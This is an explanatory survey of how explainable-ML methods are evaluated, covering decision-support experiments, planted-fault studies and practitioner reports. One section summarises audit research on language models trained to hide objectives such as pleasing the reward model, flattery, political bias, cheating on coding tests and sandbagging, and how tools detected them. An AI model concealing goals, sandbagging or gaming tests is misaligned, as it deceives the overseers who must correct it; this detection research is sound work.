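People rarely need to predict a model's output at work. More often, they make their own decisions with the model's help. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) cite an experiment in which how well people predicted a model's output did not indicate how well they made decisions with its help. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore tested explanations on professional fraud analysts.

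A large online retailer uses a model to score purchases for fraud risk. Its system automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high ones, and analysts review most of the rest. Three of these analysts reviewed past purchases in seven versions of the experiment, with 500 purchases in each. They could approve a purchase, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague.

In the first version, the analysts saw only the details of the purchase. In the second, they also saw the model's score. Three more versions each added an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast form of SHAP for models made of decision trees) or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for such models). The last two added fake explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

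Amarasinghe and colleagues did not want to rely on accuracy, because it treats all mistakes alike and the retailer does not. Their main measure was

Percent dollar regret = (revenue lost through wrong decisions) / (revenue if every decision were right)

Under their assumptions, approving a legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400 to the retailer, because the customer will probably return. Rejecting it costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one of the same size costs $300.

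| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% |
| … and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% |
| … and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% |
| … and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% |
| … and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% |

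The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding a real explanation slowed them by 6 to 16 seconds and did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue, so the choice of measure can matter a lot, although neither difference from the score alone was significant.

The real explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions when they saw only the score, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. With the fake explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information much lower. So they noticed something was wrong with the fake explanations, but their decisions were about as good as with the real ones.

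An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, with the same three analysts and the same retailer, was more favourable to explanations. The score made the analysts less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But in that study the analysts couldn't escalate, the researchers measured accuracy instead of money, and half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in reality. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions at once, so we can't tell which change led to the different result. Their own experiment had only three analysts, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also all went through the stages in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the fake ones came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations.

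### Matching summaries to articles

In the other study that Chen and Talwalkar describe, explanations made decisions worse. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looks at how conference organisers assign reviewers to papers. Organisers often start from a model's similarity scores, and in one survey 20% of them found these scores of little or no use. Real organisers would have been difficult to recruit, so Kim and colleagues designed a proxy task for 271 crowdworkers.

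For each question, participants read a short news summary and had three minutes to decide which of three articles it summarised. They also saw the model's similarity score for each article. Twelve of the 16 questions were hard, meaning the three articles shared a topic and differed only in small details. On these questions, the highest-scoring article was the right one only a third of the time.

One group saw only this and got 46.6% of the hard questions right. A second group also saw SHAP highlights, which marked the words that raised or lowered the similarity score, and got 35.2% right. A third group saw the key sentences that a summarising program picked out and got 36.7%. The best group, with 58.6%, saw the sentences in each article that most resembled those in the summary. This group was also faster, taking 32.9 seconds per hard question instead of 41.7.

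Most participants in every group that had highlights said the highlights were helpful, including those who did worse because of them. Chen and Talwalkar summarise this by saying that explanations made users more confident while their decisions got worse. The participants reported how helpful the highlights were, not how confident they felt, but they clearly misjudged the highlights' effect.

SHAP probably did badly because it explains the score, and on the hard questions the score was a poor guide. For one summary, about a volcano in Chile, the only detail that identified the right article was that rivers had risen, and SHAP did not visibly highlight it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could have this problem, since it would direct readers to whatever words the model relied on. The highlights that worked best came from a separate comparison of the article with the summary, so they did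 not explain the model.

Chen and Talwalkar conclude that researchers should develop aids for specific tasks, whether or not the aids explain a model. That makes sense when the goal is a better decision and the model is only one source of information. But it doesn't help the rejected loan applicant, who wants to understand the model's decision.

### Results across many experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles that measured how accurately people chose between given options, such as whether a review was genuine. An AI's prediction with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the prediction alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, from 7,706 participants). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with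 an explanation does better than about 54% of people given only the prediction.

Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, for example from unclear methods of assigning people to groups. The benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The benefit also did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

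Explanations in words do not seem to do much better. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, although the explanation didn't make them more accurate. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by simply accepting its answers.

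Explanations helped in some studies, though the averages don't show it. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that lay readers of radiology reports were more likely to reach the right answer when they had explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible account of why results differ. It compares how well an ideal decision-maker could do using only people's unaided answers with how well it could do using the explanation as well. In an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, explanations reliably improved people's decisions. In another, on whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations added hardly anything to what people's own answers already reflected, so people had little to gain from them. The same may be true of the fraud analysts, since Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model detected the same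 signs of fraud as the analysts did.

People might also need time to learn how to use an explanation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) examines 74 studies of people working with AI and finds that only 10 told participants in any condition whether their decisions were right. None of the 74 varied this feedback to measure its effect. People who never find out which of their decisions were wrong have little chance to learn when an explanation should make them suspicious.

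### Helpful but false

Haag could not compare correct explanations with incorrect ones, because most of the studies did not report how valid their explanations were. We therefore can't tell from the average benefit of 0.09 whether people gained from learning the model's real reasons or from something else. The main objection to judging explanations by their use is that a false explanation may persuade, comfort or even help people.

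There is evidence that explanations can persuade and reassure people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model led people to follow the AI's predictions more often but did not make their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the predictions already had some sense of when to trust the AI, since they followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. In *GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for medical non-experts, people who saw LIME explanations trusted the system about as much as those who saw counterfactuals, although they understood it significantly less well.

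Researchers who favour tests of use reply that studies should score how well people do the task and ignore how they rate the explanation. An explanation that persuades people to accept wrong answers will get a bad score, however much they like it. The fraud and matching studies support this reply, because in both the ratings would have given the wrong impression.

Ratings also vary a great deal between people. *System Explanations* (Voorhees, 2021) reports a pilot study at NIST, the US standards institute, in which six judges used a five-point scale to rate how comprehensible they found explanations from systems that decide whether one text follows from another. Their agreement was only about 0.4, where 1 would be perfect. More than half of the explanations got both a rating of "poor" or worse and a rating of "good" or better, and 32 got all five ratings.

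Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't rule out false explanations that help. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would score well on such a test, and the score would be a fair measure for someone who only wants to make good decisions. But an auditor trying to find out whether the model discriminates would learn nothing from the highlights.

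With the right task, a test of whether an explanation is useful can come closer to testing whether it is true. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the model's output on new images without any maps, so a map that merely gave away each answer would not have helped. To do well, participants had to learn something about the model that carried over to other inputs. But they could do this without learning the model's real reasons, because if two features always occur together, people can predict the output correctly from the one the model doesn't use. Rawal and colleagues' metric AXE has the same weakness.

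Explanations can be judged by their usefulness instead of their truth when the test uses the task that matters and conditions stay the same. A retailer whose goal is to reduce fraud losses can reasonably choose the screen that reduces them most. But an explanation is useful to an applicant who wants to contest a decision only if it is true.

### One task, one group of users, one model

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that results from one task would eventually help predict results in others, but so far there is little sign of this. The map that best helped people spot a model's reliance on snow was not the best one for leaves, and no map helped with foxes. Haag found that even an explanation's broad type did not predict whether it would help. A lender who reads that SHAP slowed down fraud analysts learns very little about whether it would help a loan officer or a customer.

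It also matters who the users are. Crowdworkers matching news summaries lack the knowledge that a conference organiser has about reviewers. Kim and colleagues present their task as a first test for promising methods, not as a substitute for the real task. Experts may also use the same explanation differently. In interviews with Amarasinghe and colleagues, the fraud analysts wanted further context that a crowdworker could not have asked for, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

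A different model can also overturn a result. On the hard matching questions, SHAP explained a model that was usually wrong. With a model that was usually right, the same highlights might have helped, or people might have done just as well by accepting the answer with the highest score.

These studies also don't show how much more a good explanation could have helped. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended comparing a method's explanations with ones written by people, but neither the fraud study nor the matching study did this. If a senior analyst's notes had also failed to help the three fraud analysts, the problem would probably have been the task, not LIME or SHAP.

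Running a new study for every combination of task, users and model would be slow and costly. As a first step, Chen and Talwalkar suggest training a machine-learning model on exactly what a user would see, including the explanation, and testing whether it can find the right answer. In the fraud setting, the result of this test agreed with the negative result from the analysts. If the trained model does no better with the explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little information about the answer. If it does better, people may still not notice or understand the information it used, so the method can only help researchers decide which explanations are worth testing on people.

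All these tests also require knowing the right answer to the task, though not the right explanation. The retailer's records showed which purchases were fraudulent, and Kim and colleagues edited their summaries so that only one article fitted. Someone who suspects that a model relies on the wrong feature usually has no such record, unless researchers planted the fault.

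## Experiments with planted faults: whether explanations help find what is wrong with a model

Suppose an engineer changes a loan model's training data so that the model learns to reject anyone who applies by phone. She gives the model to colleagues who don't know what she did, shows some of them explanations of its decisions, and counts how many find the fault. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, first on image classifiers and later on language models.

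The engineer has a right answer that doesn't come from an explanation, which faithfulness tests on ordinary models lack. She can confirm it by changing "phone" to "online" in some applications and seeing whether the decisions change. She needs this check because, as Hedström and colleagues warned, the model may have learned something other than what she intended.

But the planted fault is the only thing she knows about the model. Her colleagues could still find it from an explanation that names the phone along with four features the model ignores, but not from one that is right about everything except the phone. The experiment therefore shows whether explanations help people find this particular fault, a narrower question than whether they give the model's real reasons.

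### Faults in data, weights and inputs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in a model's training data, its weights, and the inputs it received after training. They then examined the maps that attribution methods produced.

| Fault | How they planted it | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Every bird in the training data against a sky, every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
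| Wrong labels | 10% of training labels flipped | A mislabelled picture's map looked much as it did when the label was right |
| Reset weights | Trained weights replaced with random ones, layer by layer | Guided backpropagation and similar methods hardly reacted |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Pictures of clothes given to models trained on other things | Maps often looked like those of a model trained on clothes |

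The third row repeats the randomization check described earlier. For the first row, a test confirmed that the classifier relied on the background, since it correctly sorted 97% of images showing skies and bamboo forests with no animals.

Even with a known fault, the researchers had to decide what a correct map would look like. One version marked the whole background evenly and left out the animal. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, had by far the lowest similarity to it (0.06 and 0.08, where 1 is identical). The other version weighted the background by the attributions for the same scene without an animal, and the same two methods had the highest similarity to that one (0.89 and 0.98).

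Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. For a sound model, the median was 3 or 4, depending on the type of map. For a model trained on wrong labels, it was 1 or 2, but the testers mostly rejected that model because they could see its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended it. The researchers caution that people might rely less on the predictions in a task where they have no expertise.

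### Faults nobody suspects

Unlike the researchers in that study, an engineer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know which part of the picture to check. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer whose arthritis model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of its X-rays.

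The researchers planted three spurious features (a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in two sets of X-rays and one of dog photographs. Each feature was paired with one class. To check whether a model relied on a feature, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class paired with the feature, and normal if fewer than 10% did. The table compares maps for a model that estimates bone age from X-rays of hands, with the tag as the planted feature. A value of 1 means that two maps look identical.

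| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged X-ray, and the tag alone (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged X-ray, and the tag alone (high is a false alarm) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal model on an untagged X-ray (high means no warning) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

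An engineer who already suspects that the model relies on the tag will probably see the tag highlighted in the map of a tagged X-ray, but she would see nearly the same thing if the model ignored it. If she has only untagged X-rays, the maps help her little, because there is no tag to highlight. For three of the methods, the faulty model's maps do differ from the normal model's, but she has no normal model to compare with. For the blurred background, the methods were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

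Adebayo and colleagues then gave 200 people the tester's task and warned only some of them about possible spurious features. Without explanations, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 out of 5, with or without the warning. Explanations lowered it to 3 among people who had no warning, so they hesitated but did not reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had the warning and also saw results from concept activation, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept someone has named in advance, such as stripes. Explanations were better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be able to reveal unsuspected features.

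Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested methods that don't need an example of the fault. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier by changing a small share of its training pictures. For example, a smiley-face sticker made the classifier label a picture "bullfrog", and a real fork in the picture often made it choose "cicada". Feature synthesis tools start from a label and construct images that produce it, so an engineer who runs one on "cicada" might get something that looks like a fork.

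They first tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, locating the sticker in a picture that already contained it. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector. They then showed images from nine synthesis tools, including two of their own, to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people scored below 50% even with the best tools. No tool worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of jelly beans. The real task is harder, because an engineer has no list of options that includes the right answer.

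### Hidden behaviours in language models

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit of a language model. They had trained it to please the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can label and inspect, were among the tools that helped, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026).

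Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools, and nobody can repeat the game with people who already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to that behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

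| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's next message, set up by a helper AI | 53.2% |
| First words of the model's answer, written by a helper AI | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

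The three best tools get the model to produce more varied text, in which the agent can notice the behaviour, but they don't explain anything. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates the activity of a middle layer into words, gave little benefit overall, though they did help in some cases. With one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, although two of the helper tools raised this to 15.

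Sometimes a tool also found good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code just to pass the tests, and the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. The scoring also has a weakness, because it does not penalize an agent for nine wrong guesses if a tenth is right, whereas false accusations would count against an auditor in a real audit.

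Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, compared tools that examine a model's internals with asking the model for its reasons. They trained 720 small language models to use ten facts to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a random rule that used one to four of these facts. Some models were trained to explain their rule correctly, some to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain it at all. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without extra information, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows how often the agent was right.

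| Information besides the ten decisions | Model explains correctly | No training in explanation | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

Asking the model worked best when its explanations were true and did slight harm when they were false. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether its explanations are true, so she may find the smaller but steadier benefit of relevance patching more useful.

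Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools' scores depend on. In the car-buying models, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored. A car's colour could get a high score because the model represents colour strongly, even if colour plays no part in the decision.

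### Planted and natural faults

One objection to all these experiments is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues raised this objection themselves, noting that planting a fault usually creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a fault matters. They used seven methods to train small language models to have the same quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often. Interpretability tools still revealed the quirk much more easily in some models than in others. They also trained new models on the outputs of the first ones. With activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the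 time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the new ones. A success rate on one set of planted faults is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool will do on another set, and probably even weaker evidence of how well it will do on natural faults.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. They collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Three kinds of tool for examining a model's internals, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, had helped in earlier audits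 of planted faults but did not improve the agent's predictions.

They suggest this is because a planted fault often appears as something out of place, such as a secret word that is active inside the model although nothing in the prompt mentions it. The cause of a natural error is usually in the prompt already, so a tool has to show that it was the cause. One tool that describes internal activity in words almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but its descriptions identified one as the cause of the other in only 0.6% of cases where the edit mattered.

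This is a serious warning for anyone who relies on success with planted faults, but the two cases differ in more than the origin of the fault. The agent already had a possible cause and only had to judge whether it was right, whereas auditors of planted faults had to come up with the cause. A tool could be poor for judging a suggested cause and still be useful for finding one.

Planting a fault can also damage the model, making the fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules with a gentler method. The published versions had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. The more a model's general abilities improved with retraining, the more accurate the logit lens became, so some of the lens's poor results in Pando may be due to the damage. But in 163 models with planted medical biases, the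 relationship depended on the bias. Among models biased by a patient's race, the tools found more of the bias in those with better medical knowledge, while among those biased by gender, they found less in the models that were better at conversation. As Wang and colleagues note, these are correlations and don't prove that damage was the cause.

Zhong and colleagues argue that if tools do poorly on simple planted rules, they are unlikely to work in real audits. That follows only if planting makes the task easier, and it doesn't always. A tool that finds the same fault no matter how researchers planted it would deserve more confidence than one that succeeds on a single set of models.

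### The right fault for the wrong reasons

Another objection is that a tool can lead people to the fault without describing the model correctly. Guided backpropagation scored highest at highlighting the tag both for the faulty bone-age model and for the model that ignored the tag. An engineer who used it on the faulty model would find the fault, but mainly because the method tends to highlight anything with sharp outlines.

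Researchers can test whether an explanation also casts suspicion on sound models by including such models and counting false alarms, as Adebayo and colleagues did. They can also plant a complete rule instead of a single fault, as in Pando, and check every fact that the investigator names. For models whose rule used four facts, relevance patching raised the investigating agent's score for naming the right facts from 34 to 57 out of 100. The agent's accuracy in predicting the model's decisions rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because prediction also required the thresholds and the way the facts combined.

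Unlike a rejected loan applicant, an auditor can check a lead by running the model, so even an unfaithful lead can be good enough. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic. These messages didn't explain anything, but they raised a suspicion that the auditing agent could test. It asked the same things as users from different companies, and the favouritism became obvious.

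### Finding, locating and fixing

An engineer who discovers that her classifier mistakes forks for cicadas still has to find the cause. In the experiment by Casper and colleagues, it was a small number of wrong labels in the training data. But reset weights or unfamiliar inputs can also produce strange answers, and each needs a different repair. Attribution maps are little help in finding the cause, since in the 2020 study they barely changed when a picture had the wrong label. Methods that rank training examples by their influence on an output are better suited. In the 2022 study, they ranked more tagged training images near the top when the model was faulty, but someone had to choose a tagged image to start from.

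Knowledge of how models are trained may help find the cause of a fault as well as an explanation tool does. Karvonen and colleagues discuss a model that answered an English question in Russian. Researchers had used a tool that describes the model's internal activity to trace this behaviour to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Claude Opus could guess the same cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

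Developers can sometimes repair a fault without finding it first. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found it easier to remove a planted tendency to hide abilities than to detect it. Their investigators classified only one of five models correctly at first and two later, and judged some sound models to be faulty. A developer who can apply such a repair to every model may not need to know which ones are faulty, but a regulator deciding whether to penalise a company does need to know.

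## Reports from practice: explanations in building, debugging and auditing models

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the faults. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance whether a model has a fault, and the people who look for one have deadlines and other tools. Most evidence about explanations under these conditions comes from interviews, surveys and case reports.

### Who uses explanations, and for what

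*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools and described what they hoped to get from them. The other 30 or so described how organisations were already using explanations.

Most of those explanations went to the organisations' own machine-learning engineers, who used them to check and debug models before release. Domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators were the next most common users. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by the decisions, although EU law is meant to let those people contest the decisions. Some methods were too slow to use this way, some could leak private data, and the explanations often conflicted with experts' beliefs about the subject.

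When that happened, organisations generally trusted the experts. One company supplied Shapley values to lenders, whose risk analysts checked before launch that a model used the same features a person would. The company found that LIME's explanations were often counterintuitive. Analysts who expect sensible reasons can catch a model that relies on something absurd, but if a company also picks its explanation method for giving sensible reasons, it may end up with one that makes every model look sensible.

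Bhatt and colleagues also list how organisations evaluated their explanations in eight uses. In three, including a loan model, the criterion was completeness, which only requires the attributions to add up to the right total. Exact Shapley values always meet this criterion, so they would pass even when they mislead the loan officer. The interviews include no measurement of how much the explanations improved a model.

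Recent surveys have had similar results. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. About 53% wanted to debug a model and 9% to comply with regulations. They most often chose a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%), while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. To check the explanations, 44% compared them with expert knowledge, 35% used quantitative metrics and 12% ran user studies. Almost a quarter did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

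Even so, 76% said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right, but 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so it is hard for them to judge whether the help was real. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

Software developers surveyed by Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, wanted more explanatory tools but found the existing ones inadequate. Practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) did not agree on what an explanation is. Even within the BBC, where internal policies call for explainability, teams interpret the word differently, according to 22 interviews described in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026).

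The use of explanations is still growing. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), practitioners have brought explanation toolkits into their daily work since 2023, and they increasingly customise SHAP and LIME to highlight the features most relevant to their audience. This makes the output easier to read, but it could also hide a fault, as it would have if an engineer had shown users of the newsgroup classifier only religious vocabulary and left out "Posting".

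### Watching people look for faults

Engineers can use explanations often without using them well. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had first interviewed six other data scientists about common problems in their work, and they built those problems into the exercise.

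| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Age set to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A model trained on 1994 data, proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours sorted into four bands (0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90) | 3 of 11 |
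| Too few examples | Only 20 errors from which to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 raised the predicted income more than any other age and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was accurate, because the model had learned to favour 38-year-olds. But the participant mistook an accurate description of what the model did for evidence that the model was right.

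Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than the others, as they should have, but they rated the explanations just as reasonable and the model just as ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready.

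Some participants had SHAP charts, and others had charts of a model simple enough to read directly. Those with the readable model interpreted their charts more accurately, although the two models were about equally good at predicting income. Since everyone had one tool or the other, the study doesn't show whether people would have found fewer problems without a tool. Kaur (2024) later wrote that several studies had found the same misuse and excessive trust among practitioners and lay users.

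*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) reported more encouraging results. The researchers used 18 interviews to design a debugging tool for image classifiers, then watched 18 practitioners use it for an hour each. The model recognised ten species of bird, and the researchers had planted several faults by choosing the training pictures. For example, cacti appeared in every training picture of a gila woodpecker and in no others. The tool offered saliency maps, a table of which species the model confused, and statistics such as how often the model relied on a cactus when it predicted "gila woodpecker".

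Participants found an average of 3.5 faults and ways to correct them, and some experienced participants found as many as seven. Many of the corrections were specific. Five people suggested adding classes, such as separate ones for male pine grosbeaks, which are red, and females, which are yellow.

But they tended to look only where the model made mistakes. They often overlooked species that the model classified correctly for a bad reason, unless the researchers prompted them or they found the problem by chance. Explanations should be especially valuable for such faults, because test scores don't reveal them.

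Participants also rarely asked whether the explanations were faithful, and only two wanted to know how the tool computed its saliency maps. The statistics relied on people's descriptions of the highlighted pixels, but a patch labelled "green wing" might have influenced the model's output through its colour, texture or shape. Four participants raised this problem. Again, nobody worked without explanations, so it is unclear how many of the faults people would have found from the pictures and the model's errors alone.

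### The horse tag and the X-ray markers

In two well-documented cases, explanations helped researchers find faults that nobody had planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. One was an older type based on local patterns in the image, and the other was a deep neural network. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.45% and 81.60%.

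The researchers explained individual answers with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the model's output back through its layers until each pixel p has a share Rₚ, such that

sum of all Rₚ = f(x)

The highest shares fell on the horse and rider for the neural network, but mainly on the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming the photograph's source.

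The researchers confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits would be good evidence even if the heatmap had been wrong about the rest of the picture.

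Reading heatmaps one at a time did not reveal everything, so the researchers used a computer to group similar heatmaps across the whole collection, and a person could then inspect each group. For horses, it found four groups: the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the hurdles at riding events. The grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network. Engineers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue padding. People had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers.

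In the other case, networks built to detect COVID-19 relied on the left and right markers in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained these networks themselves, following the methods of recently published systems. The 408 positive images came from scientific articles and websites, and the negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US institution.

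The first sign of trouble was the drop in performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Simpler models did no better there. Counting only patients whose X-rays showed visible signs of the disease did not help either. Saliency maps then highlighted the markers, the image edges and the position of the shoulders, among other things.

To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The positive image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280, and the negative image's rose by 13.85, which multiplies them by about a million. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. By their formula for statistical significance, none of these swaps lowered the positive image's log-odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's as much. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image,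 where they tended to be in positive ones, also raised its log-odds far more than most random patches did.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanations should be a prerequisite for using such models in hospitals. Their case supports a weaker conclusion, because testing at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps helped them find out what. The difference in markers is also visible in the average images they printed from each collection, so someone who compared those averages before training could have suspected the markers without any explanation of a model.

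### The cases nobody writes up

Engineers are unlikely to publish an account of studying 200 heatmaps and finding nothing, or of spending a week on a false lead. We therefore can't judge from success stories how often explanations lead people to a real fault. Bhatt and colleagues did hear about some failures in their interviews, perhaps because organisations could remain anonymous. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the method kept picking the same unusual drivers for everyone. Another company used heatmaps to study why its smile detector made mistakes, but could not do this across 100 million video frames.

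Case reports also have no comparison group. Apparently nobody had noticed the horse tag in years of using the photographs, which suggests that the heatmaps helped, but most people who used the photographs were not looking for faults in them. Another engineer might have found the tag in the same time by covering parts of each picture and rerunning the classifier.

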